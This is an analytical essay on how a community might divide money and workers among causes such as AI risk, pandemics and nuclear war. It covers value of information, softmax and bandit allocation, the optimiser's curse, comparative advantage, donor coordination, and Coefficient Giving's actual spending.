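Suppose a community has 100 units of money to spend. Cause A certainly does 1 unit of good per unit spent. Cause B does 3 if a disputed claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the community has credence 0.25 in the claim. The expected value of B is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per unit spent, so without more research the community should give all 100 units to A, which does 100 units of good. Now suppose a perfect test of the claim costs 10 units, which leaves 90 for the causes.

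- If the claim is true (25 per cent), the community puts 90 units into B and does 270 units of good.
- If the claim is false (75 per cent), it puts 90 units into A and does 90.

The expected total is 0.25 × 270 + 0.75 × 90 = 135. Each unit left after paying for the test does 1.5 units of good on average, so the test is worth buying for up to about 33 units. Economists call this maximum price the *value of information*.

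Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the credence in the claim to 0.57, and the community should pay up to 20 units for it. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the credence to one third. B is then worth 1 per unit, the same as A, so the test is worth nothing. Research can therefore change a community's beliefs considerably and still be useless if no result would change how it spends its money.

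How much to spend on research also depends on the size of the budget. A donor with 1 unit should pay at most a third of a unit for the perfect test, although the research costs the same whatever the donor's budget. *Prioritization when size matters*, a forum post aimed mainly at large donors, recommends choosing what to investigate partly by how far the estimate might move, since a large donor can put a lot of money into an option that turns out to be great. A third cause that was certain to be worth 0.75 per unit would look as good as B today, but there would be no point in studying it.

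In the running example, with equal stakes and constant returns, a perfect test of which cause is best would be worth up to 60 of the 100 units, because the remaining 40 would do as much good in the right cause as all 100 now do in AI risk. No such test exists, and the probability of an AI catastrophe may stay disputed until advanced AI arrives. But the community can test narrower claims, such as whether a research programme has produced anything that AI developers use.

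### Argmax and softmax

A community could fund several causes and learn from the results instead of paying for separate tests. Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech (2022) recommend this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They think the movement talks as if it should follow *argmax*, a mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value, and they see three problems with putting everything into the top option. People crowd into one field, where returns fall and there are too few mentors and managers. Nobody explores, so the community gets stuck with the best option it already knows. And when two causes are nearly level, small changes in the estimates make people switch back and forth between them. Kulveit and Leech have seen people lose years of work to this "flickering".

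They propose *softmax* instead. If *v* is a cause's estimated value per unit and *T* is a number called the *temperature*, the cause's share is

e^(*v* ÷ *T*) ÷ (the sum of e^(*v* ÷ *T*) over all causes).

As *T* approaches 0, the top-ranked option gets everything. As *T* grows, the shares become equal. Kulveit and Leech suggest starting with a high *T*, watching what each option achieves, and lowering it as the community learns.

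In the running example with equal stakes, the values are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. At a temperature of 0.1, the four exponentials are e^4 = 54.6, e^2.5 = 12.2, e^2 = 7.4 and e^1.5 = 4.5. They add up to 78.7, so AI risk gets 54.6 ÷ 78.7, or about 69 per cent.

| Temperature | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 69.4 | 15.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
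| 0.2 | 47.0 | 22.2 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 23.7 | 22.5 |

Softmax does reduce large swings in the allocation when two close priorities trade places. If AI risk and pandemics stood at 0.40 and 0.39 and then swapped, argmax would move all 100 units, while softmax at a temperature of 0.1 would move fewer than 5.

The temperature is hard to choose. Nothing in the formula favours 0.1 over 0.2, and the choice moves 22 units into or out of AI risk. The right temperature also depends on the scale used to measure value. If the community multiplied all its value estimates by ten and kept the temperature at 0.1, AI risk would get practically everything. Softmax is also sensitive to how people list causes. Entering AI risk twice, with the same value each time, raises its total share from 69 to 82 per cent.

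Exploration also involves a sacrifice. With constant returns, the split at 0.1 does about 34 units of expected good, compared with 40 for funding only AI risk. Losing 6 units is worthwhile if the community learns something it can use from spending on the other causes. But it may learn nothing from a bunker grant about whether nuclear war is the best cause to fund, and then a cheap study would have been a better use of the money.

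Kulveit and Leech admit that a cleverer argmax could avoid all three problems by comparing whole portfolios instead of single causes, and by counting crowding, switching costs and the value of learning. The allocation formula already accounts for crowding. They defend softmax on the grounds that people can't calculate the best portfolio, so they copy a ranking from a few central organisations and all choose the top cause. Softmax is a rule of thumb that does less damage than this. Two weeks after publishing, one of them conceded in a comment that the post should have discussed bandit methods, which are optimal in some settings where softmax is not.

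### Lessons from slot machines

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull earns some money and reveals something about that machine, so the gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others.

Softmax can do badly here. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, consider two machines. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 slightly more than half the time and otherwise nothing, so it is a little better on average. If its first pull pays nothing and the temperature falls too fast, the gambler may never try it again, and will lose a little on every later pull. But if the temperature falls too slowly, the gambler keeps wasting pulls on the worse machine long after identifying it. No steadily falling temperature avoids both problems in every case,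 because the rule uses only the average payouts, not the number of pulls behind each average. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this by giving each machine its own amount of randomness, which shrinks as the gambler tries it more often. A community could likewise explore more in fields it has barely studied, and not give up on a new field because its first two grants failed.

Softmax does much better when there are many good options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, prove that it then comes close to the best achievable performance, because when it randomly picks an option other than the leader, that option is usually nearly as good. So softmax may be better suited to choosing among hundreds of grant proposals within a field than to dividing a budget among four causes.

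The *Gittins index* solves the gambler's problem exactly when the gambler knows the prior probabilities, the machines are independent and later rewards count for less. It scores each machine on both its expected payout and the value of what the gambler might learn from playing it, and the gambler always plays the machine with the highest score. Suppose causes A and B from the first example are two such machines, the community gets a new budget every year, and one year of funding B reveals whether it works. If next year's good counts 90 per cent as much as this year's, B has an index of 2.3, against 1 for A. The community should therefore start with B, although B has a lower expected value and is 75 per cent likely to fail. It should start with A only if next year's good counts less than a third as much as this year's.

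The optimal gambler follows the Gittins rule, which explores by playing one machine at a time. Wanting to learn is therefore not in itself a reason for splitting the budget permanently. In practice, though, a small pilot may reveal as much as spending a full year's budget, which favours giving B a modest grant. The Gittins rule is also not reliably optimal when projects affect one another, as causes do.

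Another bandit method, *Thompson sampling*, closely resembles a proportional split. It dates from 1933 and picks each option with a probability equal to the current credence that it is best. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) illustrates it with simulated trials of a treatment that works for 45 per cent of patients and a control that works for 30 per cent. As results come in, the rule assigns more patients to the better treatment. This justifies proportional shares without appealing to fairness, but only where spending produces evidence. Doctors can see whether a patient recovers, but a community that spends 20 units a year on preventing nuclear war learns little from another year without one, because there probably would have been no war anyway. Its shares could therefore stay at 40/25/20/15 indefinitely.

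### The optimiser's curse

The ranking may be wrong in a predictable direction, by overrating the top priority. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because they are likely to have overestimated that option's value. The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats their example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85.

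The standard correction pulls each estimate towards a *prior*, meaning what one would have guessed before studying the option. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains the formula. The estimate gets a weight of

1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²),

and the prior gets the rest. If true values have a spread of 100 lives and errors a spread of 50, the weight is 0.8, and with a prior of zero an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. If errors have a spread of 200, the weight is only 0.2.

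titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities, half with the small errors and half with the large ones, all drawn from the same range of true values. The top estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives, and correcting every estimate did slightly better still.

If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share a prior, the correction shrinks them without changing their order. The top-ranked option is still the best bet, so the curse alone gives no reason to spread a budget when returns are constant. But when returns are logarithmic, the correction changes each option's share of the budget. The table treats the running example's 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 as raw estimates of the good done per unit.

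| Correction | AI risk | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Other long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Weight 0.8 for all, prior 0.25 | 37 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| Weight 0.2 for AI risk and 0.8 for the rest, prior 0.25 | 31 | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Weight 0.2 for AI risk and 0.8 for the rest, prior 0 | 14 | 36 | 29 | 21 |

The last two rows differ only in the prior. AI risk keeps its lead if the community expects an unstudied cause to be about average, but falls to last place if it expects such a cause to achieve nothing.

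It is far from clear that AI risk deserves the lower weight. Estimates for AI safety research are surely much less certain than those for cash transfers, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried, but the rivals here are pandemics and nuclear war, where estimates are also speculative. The right discount depends on how widely the errors in a field's estimates vary relative to its true values, so a field with larger errors deserves no extra discount if its true values vary proportionately more too. Nobody can observe either spread directly. A discount could also correct for the same problem twice. GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefits of deworming by 0.13, because they rest largely on one experiment, and titotal thinks adding a full correction on top would be a mistake. A community that has already adjusted its credences for overconfidence runs the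 same risk.

### Keeping a field alive

If the ranking could change, the community may want to be able to act on the new one. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open. Suppose it costs 8 units to keep a small pandemics field going and 40 to rebuild it after closure, with a 25 per cent chance of wanting it back. Closing the field then has an expected cost of 10 units, so keeping it is cheaper. If the chance were below 20 per cent, closing it would be cheaper, assuming that the field would do no good in the meantime and could be rebuilt instantly.

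Rebuilding is probably slow. There is little evidence about fields abandoned and later revived, but new fields give some idea. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A pandemic could arrive before a closed programme was running again. Some options also disappear unless someone maintains them. Kulveit and Leech mention attending committee meetings so that others still see you as a serious participant.

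Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, makes a broader case for supporting several causes. Savoie thinks comparing the very best causes requires so many judgements about values and evidence that no robust winner will emerge, although weak candidates such as donkey sanctuaries are easy to rule out. The best cause may also be one that nobody has found yet. A movement rarely changes direction completely after years on a single cause, but one that already supports several can add another. Savoie therefore favours a top tier of perhaps five causes, and accepts that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary.

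Savoie also argues that returns diminish, because any one field runs short of founders, ideas and funding for new charities. Savoie recognises that this argument fails if one cause is thousands of times better than the rest. The argument about undiscovered causes still holds in that case, but it supports a search team and a willingness to change course, which cost much less than fully funding five fields.

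### When there may be no time to use the answer

Information is useless if it arrives too late to act on. Suppose the perfect test in the first example takes five years, the community holds its other 90 units until the result comes in, and it can no longer use them if transformative AI arrives first. The expected good is then 135 multiplied by the chance that the result comes in before transformative AI. Testing beats spending everything on A immediately only if that chance is above 74 per cent.

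Informed people disagree about AI timelines enough to change whether the test is worth running. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, which gives the test an expected value of 108 and makes it just worth running. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord, put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50 per cent. If that is the relevant deadline, the test's expected value is 67.5, and the community should fund A now. But a test that took only one year would still be worth about 118 on Greenblatt's figure, if the risk were the same every year. Short timelines therefore reduce the value of slow research much more than the value of quick checks.

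Ord thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80 per cent of its expected value on Ord's forecast, and a good slow project is often several times better than the next-best option. Greenblatt replies that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Greenblatt adds that most of this work will still be useful if AI takes longer.

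*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to invest in learning even if AI is quite likely to arrive early. If AI takes longer, the community will have more time to improve its understanding and more resources to act on it. The effective altruism movement has grown by roughly 10 to 25 per cent a year, and ten more years at that pace would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9. The community could then use research that pays off only in the slower scenarios to direct a much larger budget. Forethought adds that people who can work on AI takeover immediately may still do the most good by planning for an early arrival.

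AI may also make the research faster. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad (2026) puts the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50 per cent or more, and urges funders in other fields to use AI tools to do perhaps ten times as much desk research per grant. Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, also wants these funders to follow AI closely enough to notice when they should drop their current plans, and to make more grants that would still be useful if transformative AI came soon. If AI is about to speed up research on cultivated meat, for instance, regulation may become the main obstacle, and funders can start work on that now.

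## How does dividing people differ from dividing money?

A foundation can move 10 units from one cause to another by changing its budget. Nobody can move a community's people this way, because each person chooses where to work. Even if everyone agrees on the ideal division, their separate choices may not produce it.

Suppose 100 people all hold the running example's credences: 40 per cent that AI risk is the best cause, 25 for pandemics, 20 for nuclear war and 15 for other work. If each person enters the cause they think most likely to be best, all 100 go into AI risk. A second community has the same average credences, but 40 of its people are certain that AI risk is best, 25 are certain of pandemics, 20 of nuclear war and 15 of other work. Under the same rule, they split 40/25/20/15.

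The second community may do more good, since its split is best if returns are logarithmic and stakes are equal. But it reaches that split only because every member is overconfident. If they listened to one another and all adopted the group's average credences, they would all move to AI risk. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) finds a similar trade-off in models of scientists who mistrust evidence from people they disagree with. Lasting disagreement may help the group test every plausible theory, but stronger mistrust makes the scientists' beliefs less accurate on average.

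### When everyone agrees

In an example from Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than model building. Each of them sensibly chooses X-rays, so nobody builds models, although the group would have a better chance if some did. Kitcher asks how a research community should deal with this problem.

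Kitcher supposes that *n* people working on a method have a chance of success of

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance that the method would work with unlimited labour, and *k* measures how quickly extra people bring it close to that limit. If only one of two methods can work, the best number of people for the better method, out of *N*, is

*N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*.

With 100 people, chances of 0.40 and 0.25, and a *k* of 0.02, about 62 people (50 + 0.47 ÷ 0.04) should use the method that everyone thinks is more likely to work. The other 38 should use the less likely one.

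The same reasoning extends to the four causes, if success means solving whichever one is really best.

| People a field needs to reach half its potential | Best division of 100 people | Chance of success | Chance if all 100 enter AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 36/26/22/16 | 73% | 40% |
| 35 | 52/28/17/3 | 43% | 35% |
| 69 | 72/25/3/0 | 27% | 25% |

Dividing people helps a lot when small fields can achieve most of what large ones can, and very little when every field needs most of the community.

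Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. If each of two methods needs less than half the workforce to reach its full potential, the community should fully staff both. If each needs the whole workforce, everyone should work on the better one. A small community may therefore have good reason to concentrate its people on one method even if a larger community with the same beliefs should divide them.

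Someone can believe that AI risk is the most likely top priority and still choose to work on pandemics. Kitcher thinks this choice makes sense only for someone who is trying to help the whole group succeed and considers what the others are doing. Less noble motives can also produce a good division. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) explains that, in Kitcher's work, scientists who share the credit for a discovery have a reason to avoid crowded theories.

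Suppose the people who chose the right cause share one unit of credit equally, and the size of the field doesn't affect whether it succeeds. If all 100 people work on AI risk, each can expect 0.40 ÷ 100 = 0.004 units, while someone who moved alone to pandemics could expect 0.25. People would keep moving until the split reached 40/25/20/15, where everyone can expect 0.01. People who only want credit would therefore divide in proportion to the credence in each cause, while altruists who ignored one another would all choose AI risk.

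Credit can also cause crowding. *A Unified Model* describes an argument by Brock and Durlauf that if a theory becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it, a community can get stuck on an inferior one. Kulveit and Leech complain that effective altruists have given high status to working on AI and little to anything else. If they are right, people who care about status will make the crowding worse.

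### Comparative advantage

These examples treat people as interchangeable, but their skills can matter more than the ranking of causes. Suppose a biosecurity specialist would produce 1 unit of work a year in biosecurity and 0.3 in AI safety. Even if a unit of AI safety work is worth twice as much, the specialist would do only 0.6 units of good there, compared with 1 in biosecurity, and should stay. A newcomer who would produce 0.3 units in either field should choose AI safety. The specialist should move only if AI safety work is more than 3.3 times as valuable per unit.

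The specialist can work this out without knowing what anyone else will do. *Comparative advantage* depends on other people, and it can favour a job that someone does relatively badly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two people and two jobs, in which the numbers are how much good each person would do.

| | Research | Outreach |
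|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should work there, for a total of 11 units. If each job needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, because the reverse gives only 6. Carlie is better at research than Dave, but moving Carlie there from outreach loses 5 units, while moving Dave loses only 3.

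This advice depends on people responding to one another's choices. If Dave is going to do outreach regardless, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research. The advice also depends on which skills are scarce. A forum post on *comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the example of a biologist with activism experience who might normally do the most good by researching meat substitutes. If the world had plenty of such researchers and too few activists, the biologist should go into advocacy instead.

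80,000 Hours argues that taking a job someone else would have taken can still do good, because it frees that person to do something else. Suppose Amy takes a job worth 10 units of good that Bob would have done just as well, and Bob then takes one worth 8. The community gains 8 units from Amy's decision. If Bob would instead leave for work that Amy thinks is useless, she should count the gain as zero. In a community that disagrees about causes, how much good Amy thinks she does can therefore depend on where Bob goes next.

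To judge comparative advantage properly, people would need to know how well everyone else could do every job. 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the job where one would individually do the most good, then looking for evidence about other people. Applicants can ask an employer how good the next-best candidate is and what that person would do if rejected. Comparison is easier in small groups. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better manager and Matt would earn more, which helped them decide that Todd should run it.

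### Why careers are harder to move

An unsure donor can give 40 per cent of a budget to AI risk and 25 per cent to pandemics. A worker usually can't divide a career this way, because someone who spends a day or two a week in each of several fields may never become expert in any. To divide its people proportionally, a community therefore needs different people to choose different fields.

Expertise also takes years to build, and much of it is useless elsewhere. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics. Persuading a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a lot of money. But more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, and their extra output may have more than covered the cost.

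Changing field can be difficult even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A reference from someone who publishes in the new field appears to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, which suggests that a community could make moves easier by introducing newcomers to people already in the field. These are academic measures, and someone who does badly by them might still do more good in a neglected field.

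How much better a new job must be to justify moving also depends on how long the work will matter. Suppose a person must retrain for three years and does no good during that time. With 30 years of work left, they should move if the new job would do at least 11 per cent more good a year (30 ÷ 27). If they expect advanced AI to make their work irrelevant in five years, the new job would have to do 2.5 times as much good a year (5 ÷ 2). Short timelines may increase the value of AI work, but they make it harder for people in other fields to move into it in time.

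A field can also absorb only as many newcomers as it can train. Suppose AI safety has 20 people who can supervise others, and each can take two newcomers a year. If 100 people arrive at once, 60 will have to wait or work without guidance. A donor can pay all 100 salaries, but can't immediately provide the 30 extra supervisors those 60 would need. The field could take more people later, once some of the first 40 were ready to supervise. In the meantime, some of the other 60 might do more good working on pandemics, even if everyone agrees that AI risk should eventually have most of the community's people.

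### Is talent scarcer than money?

In memos for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent limits AI safety more than a shortage of funding does. They are well informed, and some run organisations that hire, but their view is not a measurement of how much good another worker or another million dollars would do.

The best recent figures come from a Rethink Priorities survey of 25 attendees at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations that build the effective altruism movement. They rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy scored 6.8 out of 7, and management, policy expertise and media skills also rated highly. Philosophical training scored 3.0. If AI safety has similar needs, recruiting more junior researchers won't remove its main bottleneck,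 and may make it worse by adding people who need managers.

The survey also asked how much money an organisation would need to receive to be indifferent between two outcomes of a hiring round.

| Average value to the organisation | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice candidate instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First-choice candidate instead of nobody | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

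If a first-choice junior candidate goes to another cause, the organisation loses about $89,000 of value when the runner-up accepts the job, and three times as much when nobody does. So when someone leaves a popular field, the field may lose much less than the value of their work.

Talent can be scarcer than funding even when funding isn't plentiful. These organisations said they could use another $86 million over the next year before an extra dollar became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time.

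The numbers are rough because some respondents found the questions too difficult, a few very high answers can raise the averages a lot, and a shorter survey sent to other organisations got only seven responses. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a focus on funding and the movement's public image, so their answers are weak evidence about AI safety research. Neither the survey nor the Summit's memos shows whether AI safety is shorter of talent than pandemic preparedness or nuclear security, which someone choosing between them would need to know.

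Money and people are also worth more together. In another 80,000 Hours example, a community has 30 people like Carlie, who each do 3 units of good in direct work or earn $4 to donate, and 30 like Dave, who each do 1 unit or earn $2. Every direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, they can pay for all the Carlies to do direct work, for a total of 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, they can pay for the other 40 people to do direct work, but the total is only 60. The community therefore does more good with the Carlies in direct work, even though they earn more than the Daves.

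### Working on a lower-ranked cause

Under 80,000 Hours' portfolio approach, people choose the job that moves the community closest to its ideal division. For example, someone with a medical background who thinks AI risk is more pressing than pandemics might retrain in machine learning if they looked only at the ranking of causes. But the community also needs biologists and doctors, and this person is probably among the best placed to fill that need. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of catastrophic biological risks, trained in medicine and chose to work on those risks partly for this reason.

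80,000 Hours admits that its earlier advice to build flexible skills sometimes encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts in a particular problem. If everyone keeps their options open, the community has many people who could move to a neglected field but few who know enough to be useful there.

Kulveit and Leech go further in their argument for softmax and say that some people should work on the second- and third-ranked causes even if everybody agrees on the ranking. They don't want people to justify that choice by exaggerating the importance of these causes or persuading themselves that advanced AI is further away. The table based on Kitcher's model supports them, at least when a small field can achieve a lot. But a person still needs to know how many others have already chosen each cause. If the best division of 100 people is 52/28/17/3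 and only 30 of the first 70 have chosen AI risk, 22 of the next 30 should go there.

A commenter on the post worried that readers would conclude that fewer people should work on AI alignment. The commenter thought the movement had too few people in AI because some underestimated the risk, some found the work intimidating and some disliked the field's culture. In the commenter's view, the shortage was worst among people with the best judgement, who often went into grantmaking, philosophy or general research instead. The authors replied that they both spent most of their time on AI.

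Others in the discussion disagreed. One thought too few people in the world worked on AI alignment, but too large a fraction of effective altruists did. Another thought other fields were progressing slowly because their best people kept leaving for AI, and that some of those fields might be essential to making AI go well. This commenter added that alignment might be important enough to justify those departures.

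These impressions date from 2022, and nobody in the exchange offered a count. Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. If many people from outside the movement will work on AI safety but few will work on another important cause, the movement should send a smaller share of its own members into AI. Of the statements about AI at the 2024 forum, respondents agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism.

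### When donors react to one another

Donors can change their plans much faster than workers, so they can easily undo one another's choices. Suppose a large donor has 70 units and wants AI risk to end up with 60 in total and pandemics with 40. A small donor has 30 units and wants the reverse. If each divides their own money in their preferred proportions, AI risk gets 42 + 12 = 54. But if the large donor gives last and fills the remaining gaps, AI risk gets 60 whatever the small donor does. For example, if the small donor gives all 30 units to pandemics, the large donor gives 10 to pandemics and 60 to AI risk.

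When one donor's gift leads another to give less, GiveWell calls this *funging*. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016) discusses how Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advised, should respond to smaller donors. Ali, an economist, warned that if the foundation always filled the gaps, donors would eventually realise that their gifts made no difference to the recommended charities, and might give to less effective ones instead. This could take a few years, since people in experiments also react slowly when their incentives change.

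Donors of similar size may instead wait for each other. An entry on *donor coordination* quotes GiveWell's example of Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will do it, they can give their own money elsewhere, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait while the charity spends time fundraising.

One solution is *splitting*, in which a large funder commits to filling a fixed share of the gap. Ali thought this was defensible, because smaller donors then know how much is left for them. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that carrying unfilled gaps over to the next year can partly undo the commitment. Suppose a charity needs 10 units and the funder promises half of whatever gap remains each year. In the first year the funder gives 5. If a small donor adds 1, the remaining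 gap is 4 instead of 5, so the funder gives 2 the next year instead of 2.5, which offsets half of the small donor's gift. If nobody else gives and the charity's needs stay the same, the funder will eventually save the whole unit.

GiveWell also discussed a compromise in which Good Ventures would fill half the gap, wait for other donors, and then fill half of what was left. If the gap were 100 and other donors gave 20, the charity would get 50 + 20 + 15 = 85. Another unit from a small donor would raise the total by half a unit, so small gifts would still matter, and the charity would be less likely to face a large shortfall.

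80,000 Hours suggests two rules that donors of any size can follow. Under the first, each interested donor covers a share of the gap in proportion to their annual giving, up to half of the charity's budget. Under the second, a donor who finds an opportunity that is clearly good enough funds it, without comparing it with every alternative, until the gap is full or they have covered half of it. The second rule lets donors specialise, because someone who understands pandemics can judge a biosecurity project without also studying AI.

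Both rules are harder to apply when donors disagree about how much a cause should get. GiveWell faced this when a donor planning to give $1 million to one of its recommended charities disagreed with its funding target. GiveWell accepted that later donors might offset earlier gifts over long periods, particularly when a charity ran out of room for more funding, but it didn't want donors constantly adjusting their gifts to reach an exact total.

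In 2016, Ali knew of no theoretical work on GiveWell's problem. Economists have since found a rule that works when each donor cares about several causes and judges the result by the cause furthest below their target. For example, suppose one donor with 10 units wants equal funding for AI risk and pandemics, and another with 10 wants equal funding for pandemics and nuclear war. If each splits their money evenly, the three causes get 5, 10 and 5. If they adjust to each other's gifts, the total for each cause will gradually approach 6.7, which both donors prefer. Under the rule, no group of donors can do better by lying about what they want or redirecting their gifts.

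In this case, it helps for the donors to react to each other, because both value pandemic work and would otherwise pay for too much of it. The result doesn't cover a donor who thinks that money for AI risk can make up for a lack of money for pandemics, as the expected-value approach assumes. The large and small donors in the first example may well think this way, and the order they give in will still determine who gets the split they want.

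## How do funders and organisations divide their resources in practice?

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has tried for a decade to divide its money between worldviews. Most of that money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that Open Philanthropy should put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. He cited diminishing returns, fairness and several practical benefits. An organisation with several causes can change direction more easily, advise donors with different values and recruit a wider range of staff. It can also judge its own record better, because ten long shots will probably include a success, while a single one may never succeed. Karnofsky meant this advice for very large funders and did not think someone giving $100,000 a year should follow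 it. He left open how big each share should be.

### The 2018 plan

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets" for three main worldviews. One put the long-term future first, one counted only people in the near term, and one counted both people and animals in the near term. Open Philanthropy would judge the grants in each bucket by that worldview's own standard. It expected that scoring every grant on a single scale would direct nearly all the capital to one worldview.

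Open Philanthropy used a hypothetical $100 million to show what a funder can miss by comparing all causes on a single scale. In the example, campaigns against cages improve 1,000 years of hen life per dollar, while GiveWell's top charities improve one year of human life for every $500. If a year of hen life counts for 0.5 per cent of a human one, the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective and should get the whole sum. Then someone finds a rare-disease treatment that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. It is less than half as cost-effective as the campaigns, so it gets nothing. Yet it would take only 1 per cent of the money and do ten times as much for people as giving the other $99 million to GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment. A funder with a separate budget for helping people could do so without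 comparing them with hens.

Open Philanthropy planned to combine several approaches to set the size of each bucket. It could give each worldview a share proportional to the probability that Open Philanthropy would endorse it after long reflection. It also wanted to account for how much was at stake under each worldview. If two worldviews have credences of 80 and 20 per cent, and opportunities are 1,000 times as good under the second, a proportional split is 80/20, while maximising expected value with constant returns gives the second everything. Open Philanthropy expected to end up somewhere in between. It also imagined deals between worldviews, such as an agreement to expand the long-term bucket if the risk of civilisational collapse proved to be above some level and shrink it if the risk proved low.

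It had not settled on a way to combine these ideas, but it had tentative numbers. It would probably give at least half of the capital to the long-term future, about 10 per cent to "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations, and at least $50 million a year each to policy and scientific research. It arrived at 10 per cent by judging that less than 1 per cent would clearly be too little and more than 50 per cent clearly too much. The board members agreed that the allocation mattered, but mostly for different reasons.

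Open Philanthropy acknowledged influences that had little to do with worldviews. It had chosen some of its policy and science causes partly out of inertia and partly because specialist staff preferred them. It planned to change budgets gradually, and often to stay in a cause even when another looked slightly better, because switching is expensive. Staff would write down their preferred allocations, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

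Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, has explained the appeal of this approach more simply. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the internal logic of a cause can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing". Anyone who multiplies probabilities by stakes for caged hens is likely to end up spending either everything or nothing on them. Berger would rather commit some of the money. Wiblin shared the intuition but said that a rigorous philosophical justification had proved hard to find. Berger's argument is a good reason to distrust a calculation in which a guess about hens can move their share of the budget from 0 to 100 per cent, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 10 and 40 per cent.

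### What Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It still has no precise formula for weighing them. In 2018 scientific research was not a worldview, but it had its own budget because a science programme would attract good advisers and build useful knowledge. The organisation may since have found better arguments for putting scientific progress first, but it may also have drawn up its worldviews to fit the programmes it already had.

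Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50 per cent above the year before (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of that. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in Coefficient Giving grants to improve the lives of people and farm animals. These figures suggest that about 40 per cent went to near-term work and up to 60 per cent to everything else, including AI risk and pandemics. The split is rough because both totals are rounded and may count grants differently.

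Funding for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or from roughly 7 per cent to 15 per cent of the total. These figures exclude other AI work, such as governance. A secondhand estimate on Longterm Wiki, for the years up to 2024, is that AI safety received about $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12 per cent, but this may cover a wider range of work.

A 60/40 split would fit the 2018 expectation that the long-term future would get at least half. No one can check whether the shares are proportional to credence without knowing the organisation's credences. Worldview diversification is consistent with almost any division that gives each worldview a substantial sum, so it explains why Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and farm animal welfare but does little to explain the amounts.

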